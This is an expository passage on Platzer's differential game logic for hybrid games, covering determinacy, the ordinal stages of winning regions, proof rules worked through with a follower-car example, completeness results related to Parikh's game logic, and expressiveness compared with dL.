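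This argument is short partly because the rule for `αᵈ` already gives Angel every state from which Demon cannot force his goal. The rules don't include strategies, but Platzer also gives an equivalent definition of the games in which strategies are functions that determine the move at each turn. This equivalence connects the sets in the table to strategies a controller could follow.

Determinacy is a much harder subject for games that can go on forever. David Gale and F. M. Stewart showed in 1953 that in some infinite games of perfect information neither player has a winning strategy. In 1975 Donald Martin proved that such a game is determined if the set of plays that one player wins is a Borel set, a set one can build from simple sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. Harvey Friedman had already shown that any proof of this would need far stronger set theory than most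 mathematics uses.

Every play of a hybrid game ends, and its final state decides the winner. Platzer therefore has no infinite plays to classify and does not need Martin's theorem. He adds that the theorem does not fit the structure of dGL, where each player's repetitions can be nested inside the other's.

The Symbolaris web page *Differential Game Logic for Hybrid Games*, which collects publications on the logic, lists an errata file for the 2015 article. In 2019, Platzer formalized the syntax and winning-region semantics of dGL in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, and used it to prove that the logic's axioms are sound.

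### What determinacy depends on

Determinacy fails if a player cannot see the other's moves. In the number-matching game from the first section, neither player had a winning strategy once the first number was hidden. Simultaneous moves have the same effect. If the controller and the environment choose which way to push the cart at the same moment, any fixed rule for the controller loses if the environment happens to push the opposite way each time, and any fixed rule for the environment loses if the controller happens to push the same way each time.

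The theorem also relies on every play having one winner. If a game can end in a draw, there may be states from which neither player can force a win. Platzer handles such games by analysing them twice, counting a draw as a loss for Angel the first time and for Demon the second. A state is a draw if Angel loses from it in the first analysis and Demon loses from it in the second.

Both players can have winning strategies if their goals are compatible. For example, if one driver wants to reach an exit and the other wants to avoid a collision, each may be able to guarantee their own goal. Butte and Platzer (2025) developed a "semi-competitive" version of dGL in which each player has their own goal.

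Chance moves also break determinacy. If a coin toss decides the game, neither player can guarantee a win, so it is more useful to ask how likely each is to win. In dGL, one can let Demon choose the result of the toss, but then a winning strategy for Angel must handle every possible result, even one with a probability of one in a billion.

Determinacy in this form is a statement of classical logic. It guarantees that one player has a winning strategy without identifying the player or the strategy, and it fails under the constructive reading described in a later section.

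### How many steps back

To find out who wins a repeated game, one can build Angel's winning region in stages. Stage 0 is the goal set X. Each later stage adds the states from which Angel can force one round to end in the stage before. Some games still have winning states missing after every finite stage. Platzer's example is

```
⟨((x := x + 1; {x′ = 1}ᵈ) ∪ x := x − 1)*⟩ (0 ≤ x ∧ x < 1)
```

In each round, Angel can either raise x by 1, after which Demon may raise it further by any amount, or lower x by 1. She wants to stop with 0 ≤ x < 1.

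Stage 0 is [0, 1). From [1, 2), Angel reaches it by lowering x once, so stage 1 is [0, 2). In general, stage n is [0, n + 1). Raising x doesn't help yet, because Demon could push it beyond any such interval.

Every number x ≥ 0 appears at some finite stage, but no finite stage contains them all. To continue past the finite stages, we need ordinals, which extend the counting numbers. The first ordinal after 0, 1, 2, … is ω. The next ones are ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and the first one after all of these is ω + ω, or ω·2. A limit ordinal such as ω or ω·2 has no immediate predecessor, so its stage is the union of all earlier stages.

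Stage ω is therefore [0, ∞), and raising x now becomes useful to Angel. From any x ≥ −1, raising x makes it at least 0, and Demon can only increase it further, so x stays in [0, ∞). Stage ω + 1 is [−1, ∞), stage ω + n is [−n, ∞), and the region first contains all real numbers at stage ω·2.

| Stage | Winning region so far |
|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1) |
| n | [0, n + 1) |
| ω | [0, ∞) |
| ω + n | [−n, ∞) |
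| ω·2 | All real numbers |

Angel's strategy is to raise x while it is negative and then lower it until it is in [0, 1). From x = −2.5 this takes at most three raises, followed by some number of reductions. Every play is finite, but Angel cannot limit its length at the start because Demon can make x arbitrarily large. After at most three rounds, however, she will know how many rounds are left, which is why −2.5 first appears at stage ω + 3.

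Platzer argues against a definition of repetition that stops at stage ω because it would miss this strategy. He also considers a version in which the player who controls a repetition must announce the number of rounds in advance, which can change the winner even in a very short game. Suppose x = 1, Angel wants x ≠ 1, and in each round Demon must set x to 0, except that once during the game he may set it to 1. In dGL, Angel wins within two rounds because she can stop as soon as Demon sets x to 0, and he can avoid doing so only once. If she has to announce the number of rounds, Demon wins by saving his exception for the last one.

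Platzer proves that stage ω is always enough for a hybrid system without an opponent. A successful run takes some finite number of rounds n, so its starting state appears by stage n. With an opponent, Angel needs a reply to each of infinitely many possible moves, and there may be no limit on how long the replies take.

Small changes to a game can greatly increase the number of stages needed to complete the winning region. In one of Platzer's games, Angel has to bring two counters below zero. She can lower the second counter only when the first is below zero, and each time she does so, Demon may raise the first by any amount. She therefore faces a new countdown of unknown length for every unit of the second counter, and the region is complete only at stage ω², which comes after ω, ω·2, ω·3 and so on. With N counters arranged this way, the region takes ω^N stages.

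The closure ordinal is the stage after which nothing more can be added. In Theorem 3.8, Platzer proves that for dGL as a whole it is at least the Church–Kleene ordinal. A well-order is an ordering in which every nonempty collection has a first element, and every ordinal measures the length of some well-order. The Church–Kleene ordinal is the smallest ordinal for which no computer program can decide which of two elements comes first in a well-order of that length.

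The proof turns any well-order that a program can compute into a game. In each round, Demon must move x to an earlier element, and Angel tries to reach the first one. Since a well-order has no infinite descending sequence, Angel wins by continuing to play. But each element enters her winning region only after all the earlier ones, so a longer order needs more stages.

A method that works backward from the goal by repeating the one-round calculation therefore never finishes on some games. To get past stage ω in the example, it would have to detect the pattern [0, 1), [0, 2), [0, 3) and jump to [0, ∞). Other games require many such jumps, following different patterns.

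If the calculation stops early, the controller can rely on the result when Angel has to reach a target, but not when she has to stay safe. For a target, each stage contains only states from which she can win, though it may miss some. For safety, the calculation starts with every state that looks safe and removes the bad ones, so stopping early leaves bad states in. For the follower car that drifts at 1 m/s, ten steps would suggest that any gap of 5 metres or more is safe, when no gap is.

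The theorem is about the worst case, and Platzer built the games in its proof to be difficult. For the original follower car, the calculation of the region finishes immediately. Checking a guess is also often easier than calculating the region. If Angel can force every round that starts in a proposed set Z of safe states to end in Z, then she wins from all of Z, however many stages the full calculation would take.

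## Proof rules for winning strategies

The proof system of dGL turns checks of this kind into formal steps. A proof starts from axioms, which are formulas true in every state, and uses rules to derive more such formulas from those already proved. Platzer proves separately that each axiom and rule is sound, so a proof of any length is correct if every step uses one of them.

### Taking a game apart move by move

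| Axiom | Formula | Reading as a game |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | `[α]φ ↔ ¬⟨α⟩¬φ` | Demon can force φ exactly when Angel cannot force the opposite |
| Assignment | `⟨x := e⟩φ(x) ↔ φ(e)` | Nobody chooses, so φ must hold for the new value e |
| Solution | `⟨x′ = f(x)⟩φ ↔ ∃t ≥ 0 ⟨x := y(t)⟩φ` | Angel needs one duration t after which she wins |
| Test | `⟨?Q⟩φ ↔ (Q ∧ φ)` | Angel must pass the test and already be at her goal |
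| Choice | `⟨α ∪ β⟩φ ↔ ⟨α⟩φ ∨ ⟨β⟩φ` | Angel needs to win only one of the two games |
| Sequence | `⟨α; β⟩φ ↔ ⟨α⟩⟨β⟩φ` | Angel plays α to reach a state from which she wins β |
| Iteration | `φ ∨ ⟨α⟩⟨α*⟩φ → ⟨α*⟩φ` | Angel wins if she can stop now, or play a round and win from there |
| Dual | `⟨αᵈ⟩φ ↔ ¬⟨α⟩¬φ` | Demon now has Angel's old moves, so she wins exactly when those moves cannot force ¬φ |

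These formulas follow the way winning regions are calculated. For instance, the choice axiom is true because Angel's region for `α ∪ β` is the union of her regions for α and β. In the solution axiom, y(t) is the value of x after time t. The axiom helps only if a formula can express y(t), as g + (w − u)t does for the follower's gap. Other motions need different methods, such as finding a condition that stays true along the whole path.

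Under the monotonicity rule, if φ implies ψ in every state, then ⟨α⟩φ implies ⟨α⟩ψ. For example, a strategy that ends with a gap of at least 5 metres also ends with a gap of at least zero.

The fixpoint rule limits what Angel can achieve when she controls a repetition:

```
from      (φ ∨ ⟨α⟩ψ) → ψ
conclude  ⟨α*⟩φ → ψ
```

If ψ holds wherever φ holds and wherever Angel can force a round to end in ψ, then ψ holds in every state from which she can win. In the filibuster game, Demon sets x to 0 or 1 in each round, and Angel wants to stop at x = 0. Let φ and ψ both be x = 0. Angel can never force a round to end with x = 0, so the premise is true, and it follows that she can win only if x = 0 at the start.

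The axioms for Demon's moves follow from these. By the dual axiom, `⟨!Q⟩φ` is the same as `¬⟨?Q⟩¬φ`. The test axiom turns this into ¬(Q ∧ ¬φ), which is Q → φ. Angel has to reach φ only if Demon passes his test, because otherwise he has already lost. Similar steps give the other forms:

```
⟨α ∩ β⟩φ          ↔  ⟨α⟩φ ∧ ⟨β⟩φ
⟨u := *⟩φ         ↔  ∃u φ
⟨w := ⊗⟩φ         ↔  ∀w φ
⟨{x′ = f(x)}ᵈ⟩φ   ↔  ∀t ≥ 0 ⟨x := y(t)⟩φ
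```

Angel's choices become "some" (∃) and Demon's become "all" (∀), in the order in which the players move.

### The loop rule

Repetition needs more than unrolling, because Demon may play any number of rounds. The loop rule reduces them all to one:

```
from      J → ⟨α⟩J
conclude  J → ⟨α×⟩J
```

If Angel can get from every state in J back into J in one round, she can keep J however often Demon repeats α. The condition J is an invariant. Platzer states the rule with the roles the other way round, so that Demon keeps the invariant while Angel repeats. For Angel as the controller, it follows from the fixpoint rule, since `α×` is short for `((αᵈ)*)ᵈ`:

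```
J → ⟨α⟩J                 premise
¬J ∨ ¬⟨α⟩J → ¬J          propositional logic
¬J ∨ ⟨αᵈ⟩¬J → ¬J         dual axiom
⟨(αᵈ)*⟩¬J → ¬J           fixpoint rule
J → ¬⟨(αᵈ)*⟩¬J           contraposition
J → ⟨α×⟩J                dual axiom
```

The fourth line means that the player who controls the repetition can break J only where J is already broken.

To prove a goal φ with this rule, we need a J that is true at the start, that Angel can restore in every round, and that implies φ. Finding J is often the hard part. If one choice of J fails, Angel may still have a winning strategy. For example, suppose we choose "the gap is exactly 5 metres" as J in the follower game. Angel cannot restore this J because she picks her speed before Demon picks his, but she can still win from a gap of 5 metres. To show that she has no winning strategy, we have to prove that Demon has one.

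### The proof for the follower car

In the follower game, Angel picks her speed u, Demon picks the leader's speed w, and the gap g then changes at the rate w − u for up to T = 0.5 seconds. We take J to be g ≥ 0, which is both the starting condition and the goal. What remains is to prove that Angel can win a single round:

```
g ≥ 0 → ⟨u := *; ?(0 ≤ u ≤ 15); w := ⊗; !(0 ≤ w ≤ 10);
         t := 0; {g′ = w − u, t′ = 1}ᵈ; !(t ≤ T)⟩ g ≥ 0
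```

Here a test of t ≤ T after the motion replaces the same condition on the differential equation. This is safe because the clock t only increases, so if t ≤ T holds at the end, it held throughout the motion.

The sequence axiom lets us work from the last move back to the first. Demon's final test turns the goal into "if t ≤ T, then g ≥ 0". The motion replaces g by g + (w − u)t and adds "for every t ≥ 0". Demon's choice of w adds "for every w from 0 to 10", and Angel's choice of u adds "for some u from 0 to 15". The result contains no game at all:

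```
g ≥ 0 → ∃u (0 ≤ u ≤ 15 ∧
            ∀w (0 ≤ w ≤ 10 →
                ∀t (0 ≤ t ≤ T → g + (w − u)t ≥ 0)))
```

In words, some u keeps the gap nonnegative for every w and every t up to T. Choosing u = 0 proves this, because the gap is then g + wt, and g, w and t are all nonnegative. The loop rule extends the result to any number of rounds, which completes the proof. The arithmetic step can be automated, since Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every such formula about real numbers.

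So far, though, the only strategy that the proof contains is to stay parked. To find all of Angel's safe choices, we drop "some u" and ask which values of u satisfy the rest. As before, Demon's strongest reply is w = 0 and t = T, which leaves the condition g − uT ≥ 0. Within the car's speed range, the safe choices are therefore exactly those with

```
u·T ≤ g
```

This set is a control envelope, meaning that the controller may pick any speed in it, by any method, and still win. When g ≥ 0, the envelope contains u = 0, so it is never empty. No larger envelope would be safe.

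### When Angel controls the repetition

Proofs of reachability goals rely mainly on the iteration axiom. Suppose Angel may lower x by 1 as often as she likes and wants to end with 0 ≤ x < 1. Let p be any set of numbers that contains [0, 1), and that contains x whenever it contains x − 1. Then p also contains [1, 2), [2, 3), and so on, so it contains every x ≥ 0. By the iteration axiom, Angel's winning region is such a set, so she wins from every x ≥ 0.

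Platzer shows that this method also gives finite proofs for games whose winning regions take more than ω stages to build. In one such game, Angel can also raise x by 1, after which Demon may raise it further by any amount, so p must also contain x whenever it contains all numbers from x + 1 upward. Since p contains every x ≥ 0, it contains [−1, 0), then [−2, −1), and so on through all the negative numbers.

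### Checking a path backward

A test at the end was enough for the follower's clock, but it would miss a condition that fails partway and then becomes true again. Suppose Angel controls the motion g′ = r, r′ = 2 and must keep g ≥ 0 throughout. She starts at g = 3 and r = −4, so after t seconds the gap is 3 − 4t + t². If she stops after 4 seconds, the gap is 3 again and she passes a final test, even though the gap was negative between t = 1 and t = 3.

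The backward check from the previous section, which Platzer calls the "There and Back Again" game, lets Demon expose this:

```
x′ = f(x) & Q(x)   ≡   t₀ := x₀; x′ = f(x);
                       (z := x; z′ = −f(z))ᵈ;
                       ?(z₀ ≥ t₀ → Q(z))
```

The variables x include a clock x₀, and t₀ stores the clock's starting value. Demon rewinds the copy z. In the example, he rewinds it by 2 seconds to a gap of −1, and Angel fails the test.

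The test begins with z₀ ≥ t₀ so that Demon gains nothing by rewinding past the start of the motion. If Angel passes the test, the game continues from x, because Demon rewound only the copy. When Demon controls the motion, the roles swap and Angel does the checking. The solution axiom does not cover motions with a condition Q, but this replacement lets the proof system handle them.

### Familiar reasoning that fails for games

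In dL, [α]φ means that every run of α ends in φ. Six principles of dL fail for games, so reasoning about every run does not always carry over to what a controller can force. Platzer proves that these six are the entire difference between the axioms for hybrid systems and those for hybrid games. Four of the published counterexamples concern what Demon can force. The versions below, for Kripke's axiom, induction, vacuity and Gödel generalization, swap the players.

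According to Kripke's axiom K, if a player can force "φ implies ψ" and can also force φ, then the player can force ψ. The counterexample is

```
(x := 1 ∪ x := 0); y := 0
```

Angel can force x = 1 by choosing the first option, and she can force "if x = 1, then y = 1" by choosing the second, because then x is not 1. But she can't force y = 1, since y always ends at 0. The first two guarantees don't combine to give y = 1 because they need different strategies, and she can play only one.

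The induction axiom fails for a related reason. Imagine a robot that is running (x = 1) and has one spare battery (a = 1). In each round, Angel either uses the spare or shuts the robot down, and Demon decides how many rounds there are:

```
((x := a; a := 0) ∪ x := 0)×
```

Angel can ensure that whenever Demon stops, the robot, if running, can run for one more round. This holds at the start because of the spare, and afterward because she keeps the robot shut down. The axiom would imply that she can keep the robot running forever, but the spare lasts only one round. The loop rule avoids this mistake because its premise must hold in every state where the robot is running, including the state with no spare left.

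Harel's convergence axiom concerns progress toward a target. In its counterexample, Angel wants x ≤ 0, starting from x = 2 and y = 1, and decides how often to repeat

```
(x := x − y; y := 0) ∩ x := x − 1
```

Demon can take the first option every time, so that x falls to 1 and stays there. The axiom would still allow a proof that Angel reaches 0, because it relies on progress that is guaranteed only while Demon takes the second option, which keeps y at 1 and makes x fall by 1 in the next round. Harel's corresponding rule remains sound because it requires progress from every relevant state. But it also requires a limit on the number of rounds at the start, so it can't prove that Angel wins the game in which Demon raises x by any amount.

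Under the Barcan axiom, if Angel can choose a suitable number after a game, she can also choose one before it. This fails when Demon can raise y for as long as he likes. Angel can choose an x ≥ y after he stops, but he can exceed any x she chooses beforehand. The warehouse robot in the blocked aisle can't promise an arrival time for the same reason.

The last two principles can fail when a player gets stuck. Vacuity means that a fact stays true if the game doesn't change any of its variables, and Gödel generalization means that a player can force anything that is true in every state. In `y := 0; ?(y = 1)`, Angel always fails her test, so she can't win with the goal x = 0 even if x is 0 throughout. Similarly, "true" holds in every state, but she can't force it in the game `?false`. The follower with a minimum speed got stuck in the same way. Both principles become sound if we also prove ⟨α⟩true,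 which means that Angel can finish the game α without getting stuck.

### Two goals that Angel can't achieve together

The most important practical consequence is that two separate safety proofs may not yield one controller that is safe in both respects. In the convoy game, Angel moves first and the gap must stay between 0 and 4 metres. She can keep it at or above 0 by standing still. She can also keep it at or below 4, if it starts there, by driving at 10 m/s or more, because the leader can't pull away from her. Each goal is provable separately, but there is no starting gap from which she can achieve both.

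The envelopes show why. With T = 0.5, the first goal requires u ≤ 2g. The second requires u ≥ 2g + 2, because Angel must allow for a leader that drives at 10 m/s for the full half second. At a gap of 3 metres, the follower would have to drive at no more than 6 m/s and at least 8 m/s. If T were 0.4 seconds, the conditions would become u ≤ 2.5g and u ≥ 2.5g, so only u = 2.5g would satisfy both.

A designer with several requirements should therefore prove them as a single goal, with one invariant that covers them all. Alternatively, the designer can choose a rule that always permits some action, and then check each requirement in dL. Those proofs do combine, because they all concern the same set of runs.

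### What a finished proof establishes

The proof for the follower car covers every starting gap g ≥ 0, every leader speed from 0 to 10 m/s, every time between decisions up to T, and any finite number of rounds. No set of test drives could cover all of these. But the proof is about the model, and the real car may differ from it. If the computer takes 0.6 seconds between decisions instead of 0.5, a follower driving at 10 m/s with a 5-metre gap can travel 6 metres before it reacts.

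The proof also uses exact real numbers, while software rounds them. At a gap of 4.96 metres, the highest safe speed is 9.92 m/s. A program that rounds the gap to 5 metres would allow 10 m/s, and the cars could overlap by 4 centimetres. The proof doesn't rule out programming mistakes either, which requires separately verifying the code against the rule u·T ≤ g.

According to Symbolaris, the theorem prover KeYmaera X implements dGL. Its implementation relies on uniform substitution, a rule that replaces every occurrence of a placeholder in a proved formula with a specific formula.

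Platzer describes a proof as a certificate that a winning strategy exists. For the follower, the proof also supplied the moves, first u = 0 and then the whole envelope. Other proofs may not, because the determinacy axiom allows a proof that Angel wins by showing that Demon doesn't, without naming any of Angel's moves. In that case, knowing the winning region reduces the controller's task to finding an action that stays on course to win, but that search can still be difficult when there are infinitely many actions.

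## What the proof system can prove: from Parikh's game logic to hybrid games

The dGL rules are sound, so every formula with a proof is true. Completeness is the converse, that every true formula has a proof. If the rules lacked an important axiom, a controller could be safe and a designer would still be unable to prove it. Logicians had asked about completeness for simpler games long before anyone added differential equations, and they found the question very hard.

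### From programs to games

In 1976 Vaughan Pratt introduced dynamic logic for reasoning about ordinary programs. Its formulas, like those of the later dL, state that some run or every run of a program ends in a state that satisfies a given condition. Between 1983 and 1985 Rohit Parikh added the dual operator, which turned the programs into games. *Completeness for Game Logic* (Enqvist, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) describes the programs of the older logic as one-player games.

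The basic games in Parikh's logic are symbols, such as a and b, with no fixed meaning. A model consists of a set of states and, for each symbol and each goal, the states from which Angel can force that goal. The only condition is that if Angel can force a goal from some state, she can also force any larger goal from there. A formula is valid if it is true in every state of every model. For example, ⟨a ∪ b⟩P ↔ ⟨a⟩P ∨ ⟨b⟩P is valid because it holds whatever games a and b stand for.

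dGL takes over Parikh's operators for choice, sequence, test, repetition and role swap, along with the axioms for them. The differences lie in what the players play on:

| | Parikh's game logic | dGL |
|---|---|---|
| Basic games | Symbols that each model interprets | Assignments, tests and differential equations |
| States | Points with no internal structure | Real values for all the variables |
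| Moves | Whatever the model's basic games allow | Also any real duration, so uncountably many |
| Can an algorithm decide validity? | Yes, in exponential time | No |

An algorithm can already decide which formulas of Parikh's game logic are valid. Completeness still matters because it would show that a short list of natural axioms is enough to prove every valid formula.

### Parikh's conjecture

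Parikh proposed a proof system for game logic and conjectured that it was complete. For decades, logicians could prove this only for formulas without the dual operator or for formulas without repetition.

The combination is difficult because Angel's repetitions are least fixpoints, Demon's are greatest fixpoints, and a game can nest them to any depth. The standard logic for such nesting is the modal μ-calculus, where ⟨a*⟩P becomes μX.(P ∨ ⟨a⟩X) and μX stands for the smallest set X that satisfies the condition. Enqvist and colleagues explain that game logic reaches every level of nesting in the μ-calculus, while program logic of Pratt's kind reaches only the low levels. The usual completeness proof for programs builds a model by merging states that agree on a finite list of formulas, but this merging fails for games.

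Enqvist and colleagues announced a proof of the conjecture in 2019. They translated each valid game formula into the μ-calculus, took a proof of the translation in a system called Clo, and converted it through three intermediate systems into a proof from Parikh's axioms. Afshari and Leigh had introduced Clo in 2017 and argued that it was complete.

Proofs in Clo can be circular. A branch may stop when it returns to formulas it has already reached, provided that it has unfolded the same greatest fixpoint along the way. Names attached to the formulas record this unfolding. Circular proofs are sound for the same reason that Demon could win the filibuster game by always returning to a good state.

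Clo itself is incomplete. Kloibhofer (2023), in *A note on the incompleteness of Afshari & Leigh's system Clo*, constructed two formulas such that at least one is true in every state, though neither is valid alone. Every attempt to prove this in Clo returns to the same pair of formulas along different branches. On one branch, both formulas descend from the first of the original pair, and on another, both descend from the second. In the obvious attempt, the names allow the first branch to stop but not the second. Kloibhofer shows that every other attempt has the same problem, so Clo cannot prove this valid statement.

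The 2019 argument therefore fails at its starting point, because the translation of a valid game formula may have no proof in Clo. Kloibhofer's example shows a gap in Clo, not in Parikh's axioms, so it doesn't refute Parikh's conjecture, which Kloibhofer lists as open again. The μ-calculus was less affected, because an older completeness proof by Igor Walukiewicz does not use Clo.

### Adding sabotage

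*Complete Game Logic with Sabotage* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2024) avoids Clo by extending the logic with a single move, `~a`, which lets Angel claim the basic game `a` for herself. If she later has to play `a`, she skips it, and if Demon has to play it, he loses. Demon can claim `a` in the same way with `~aᵈ`. A claim lasts until the other player makes a new one.

In one of their examples, two bridges cross a river:

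```
(~aᵈ ∩ ~bᵈ); (a ∪ b)
```

Demon sabotages one of two bridges, and then Angel chooses which to cross. If she just wants to get across, she takes the other one. If only bridge a leads where she wants to go, Demon sabotages it and she loses.

Sabotage lets players store a yes or no and test it later, by claiming one of two symbols for Angel and the other for Demon. The original game logic has no such memory, which limits what it can express. A μ-calculus formula names each fixpoint, so it can jump back from inside several nested loops to any of them. In game logic, a player who finishes a round can only repeat or leave that loop. About twenty years after Parikh's work, logicians proved that this makes game logic strictly less expressive than the μ-calculus. With sabotage, a game can record which loop comes next and make a player lose for going anywhere else.

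Abou El Wafa and Platzer proved that game logic with sabotage can express exactly what the μ-calculus can. They then gave axioms for game logic with sabotage and proved them complete by translating proofs from the μ-calculus. From this they also obtained a complete proof system for the original game logic, the only one they knew of in 2024. That system extends Parikh's axioms, and they described the completeness of Parikh's axioms alone as still open.

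The extended logic can also be much more concise than the μ-calculus. Suppose Angel wants to cross each of a town's bridges exactly once. With sabotage, a formula can describe a game in which each bridge collapses after she crosses it, and the formula's length grows in proportion to the number of bridges. The shortest known μ-calculus formula lists every possible order of crossing, and ten bridges have 3,628,800 of them.

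Hybrid games do not need a sabotage operator for memory, because a player can store a number in a variable.

### Completeness relative to an oracle

No list of axioms can prove every true formula of dGL. To see why, consider

```
⟨(x := x − 1)*⟩ x = 0
```

Angel wins this game exactly when x is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). dGL can therefore define the natural numbers and express any statement of ordinary arithmetic about them. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no sound system with mechanically checkable proofs can prove all true statements of this kind. This limit does not apply to real arithmetic without games because its formulas cannot define the natural numbers, which is why Tarski's algorithm can decide them. The example has no opponent, so it can also be written in dL, which means dL is incomplete too.

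A proof system is complete relative to a simpler logic L if it can derive every other true formula when given all the true formulas of L.

In Theorem 4.5, Platzer proves that the dGL axioms are complete relative to any logic L that meets two conditions. First, every dGL formula must have an equivalent in L. Second, the dGL axioms must prove that each formula about a single differential equation is equivalent to its counterpart in L.

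The theorem's strength depends on the choice of L. If L were dGL, the theorem would be trivial because the oracle would supply every answer. Platzer's main example of L contains real arithmetic, differential equations and least fixpoints, but no assignments, choices, sequences or role swaps. A formula about `α ∪ β` becomes an "or" in this logic, and a formula about `α*` becomes a least fixpoint. A second example replaces the differential equations with small discrete steps and needs one extra axiom to link these steps to the differential equations.

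The theorem shows that dGL has all the rules it needs for the game operators. If a designer cannot prove a true formula, the proof is missing a fact about differential equations or fixpoints. But no computer can act as the oracle, so the theorem does not provide a method for finding proofs.

Although Platzer's axioms generalize Parikh's, the theorem does not settle Parikh's conjecture. An oracle supplies part of every dGL proof, whereas the conjecture requires Parikh's axioms to prove every valid formula without one.

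### Why the older method of proof fails

Earlier completeness proofs for programs first covered statements that all runs end in a desired state, then statements that some run does, and finally combinations of the two. This order does not work for games, because a proof that Angel wins `βᵈ` requires a proof about Demon's powers in β, and β may contain another role swap that leads back to Angel. Neither player's case can therefore be fully proved before the other's.

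The older proofs also handled ⟨α*⟩φ by counting down the remaining rounds. But Angel can be sure of winning even when no limit on the number of rounds can be fixed at the start, as in the earlier game where Demon may raise x by any amount.

Platzer instead proves all cases together. He ranks formulas first by the complexity of their games, then by the rest of their structure. Each step replaces a formula with others whose games are simpler, even if the new formulas are longer. For example, ⟨β ∪ γ⟩φ becomes ⟨β⟩φ ∨ ⟨γ⟩φ, and ⟨βᵈ⟩φ becomes [β]φ, which has one fewer dual operator. The switching between Angel and Demon cannot continue forever because every switch removes a dual operator. The process ends in formulas of L, which the oracle supplies.

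Repetition needs two different arguments. Suppose first that Demon controls the repetition and the formula F → ⟨α×⟩φ is true. Let J be the formula of L that describes Angel's winning region for this game. Three facts then hold:

```
F → J          she wins from every starting state
J → φ          Demon might stop immediately
J → ⟨α⟩J       she can play a round and still be winning
```

Each of them has one loop fewer than the original formula, so the rest of the argument provides proofs of all three. The loop rule and monotonicity then give F → ⟨α×⟩φ. In other words, the winning region itself always works as an invariant. (Platzer states this case with the players the other way round.)

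If Angel controls the repetition, the proof uses a placeholder p for an unknown set of states:

```
∀x (φ ∨ ⟨α⟩p(x) → p(x))  →  (F → p(x))
```

The formula means that if p contains all the goal states and every state from which Angel can force a round to end in p, then p contains every state in F. This is true because Angel's winning region is the smallest such set. The formula has one loop fewer than the original. Once we have proved it, we replace p(x) with ⟨α*⟩φ. The condition on the left then becomes the iteration axiom, which leaves F → ⟨α*⟩φ. The argument never counts rounds, so it does not need a limit on their number. The earlier proof that Angel can reach the interval from 0 to 1 used the same substitution.

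### Invariants are the hard part

Translation into L is necessary only for differential equations, the quantifier "some x", and invariants for the player who does not control a repetition. Platzer concludes that the hard part of proving things about hybrid games is finding short invariants, both for loops and for continuous motion.

The theorem guarantees that an invariant exists, but it may not be a useful one. The formula J above may just restate in fixpoint notation that Angel wins, in which case checking it would be as hard as the original problem. A designer needs an invariant in plain arithmetic that a computer can check.

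The earlier car that approaches a wall, braking at up to 5 metres per second squared, is a simple example. Let d be its distance from the wall and v its speed. The goal is d ≥ 0, but this isn't an invariant. A car that is 1 metre from the wall at 20 metres per second satisfies it and then crashes. Ignoring the delay between decisions, an invariant that works is

```
v ≥ 0  and  v² ≤ 10d
```

During full braking, d falls at the rate v, and v²/10 falls at the rate 2v·5/10, which is also v. The difference between them stays constant until the car stops, so the condition stays true. Checking this takes one line, but v² doesn't appear in the goal, so a person or a program has to come up with the formula.

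Continuous motion can need an invariant even without a loop. A point that moves according to x′ = y, y′ = −x travels in a circle. Its solution involves sines and cosines, which polynomial arithmetic can't express. But x² + y² changes at the rate 2xy − 2yx = 0, so the point stays at the same distance from the centre, which is enough to prove that it never hits an obstacle outside the circle. Solving the equation is a special case of finding an invariant.

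### Games that dL cannot describe

dGL might have been only a more convenient notation for things that dL can already express. For games without repetition, this is true. As with one round of the follower game, the axioms reduce such a game to a formula in which no interaction between the players remains. Platzer proves that for these games the dGL axioms are complete relative to dL. The same holds for games with repetition but no dual operator. These are the two cases that were also manageable in Parikh's logic.

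With both repetition and the dual operator, dGL can express strictly more than dL. Platzer's proof uses the game quantifier, which describes a contest with no fixed length. Demon picks a number y₀, Angel picks y₁, Demon picks y₂, and so on. Angel wins if the list of numbers passes some test φ after finitely many moves. As a formula, this would need infinitely many quantifiers:

```
∀y₀ ∃y₁ ∀y₂ ∃y₃ …  (some finite list y₀, …, yₙ passes φ)
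```

dGL can express it with one loop:

```
⟨y := (); (z := ⊗; y := (y, z); z := *; y := (y, z))*⟩ φ(y)
```

The variable y holds the list so far, which starts empty. In each round, Demon picks a number z, which the game adds to the list, and then Angel does the same. She stops when the list passes the test. Although y is a single real number, it can encode a list, for instance by interleaving the digits of the entries. The formula works only because Angel does not have to announce the number of rounds in advance.

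The rest of the proof compares two ways of defining a set. A first-order definition is a formula with a fixed, finite number of "some" and "all" quantifiers. An inductive definition starts with some elements and adds others by a first-order rule until nothing new appears, as we did when we built Angel's winning regions in stages. Platzer shows that dL defines exactly the first-order sets, once the basic arithmetic includes the encoding of lists. Yiannis Moschovakis proved that the game quantifier defines exactly the inductive sets. Some of these are not first-order, so dGL can define sets that dL can't.

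The set of all true first-order formulas, encoded as numbers, is an example. Two players can test whether a formula is true by working through it from the outside in. When it begins with "all y", Demon picks a value for y, and when it begins with "some y", Angel does. Demon chooses which half of an "and" to continue with, and Angel chooses for an "or". Once only a basic comparison such as 3 < 5 is left, Angel wins if it is true. She has a winning strategy exactly when the original formula is true.

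Every such play is finite, but longer formulas need more rounds, so no fixed number of rounds is enough for all of them. One dGL formula with a loop covers every case, but a dL formula for the same set would amount to a first-order definition of first-order truth, which Tarski proved impossible.

This difference in expressive power rarely matters in a proof about a particular controller. Once a designer has an invariant in plain arithmetic, they only have to check one round, and dL can express that check if the round contains no further loops.

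At the other extreme, Platzer points out that dGL can express games in which a player can always win but has no "hyperelementary" winning strategy. Hyperelementary strategies include far more than computer programs can carry out, so when the controller is that player, the formula stating that the controller can win is true, but nobody could program it to win.

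## Games in which both players steer at the same time

In the cart game from the first section, the controller could escape only because the environment had to hold each push for up to a second. The controller copied the push, and the cart was moving at 4 metres per second before the environment could change it. If the environment may instead reverse its push at any moment, it can switch back and forth so quickly that a controller that copies it never builds up speed. If the controller stops copying and pushes in the direction of travel, the environment cancels that push, and the cart continues at whatever tiny speed it has. At a millimetre per second, it would need almost three hours to cover 10 metres, and the environment can make the speed even smaller.

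Taking turns is a good model of decisions made at intervals, but not of turbulence, which changes faster than any control loop runs, or of a pursuit in which two aircraft keep turning in response to each other. Dividing the motion into short rounds does not solve the problem, because one player has to hold an input for the length of a round, and the winner may depend on which player does.

A differential game has no rounds. Its state x moves according to

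x′ = f(x, y, z)

where the controller continuously chooses y from a set Y and the environment continuously chooses z from a set Z. Either input may jump at any time. The theory goes back to Rufus Isaacs, whose book *Differential Games* appeared in 1965.

### Reacting without seeing the future

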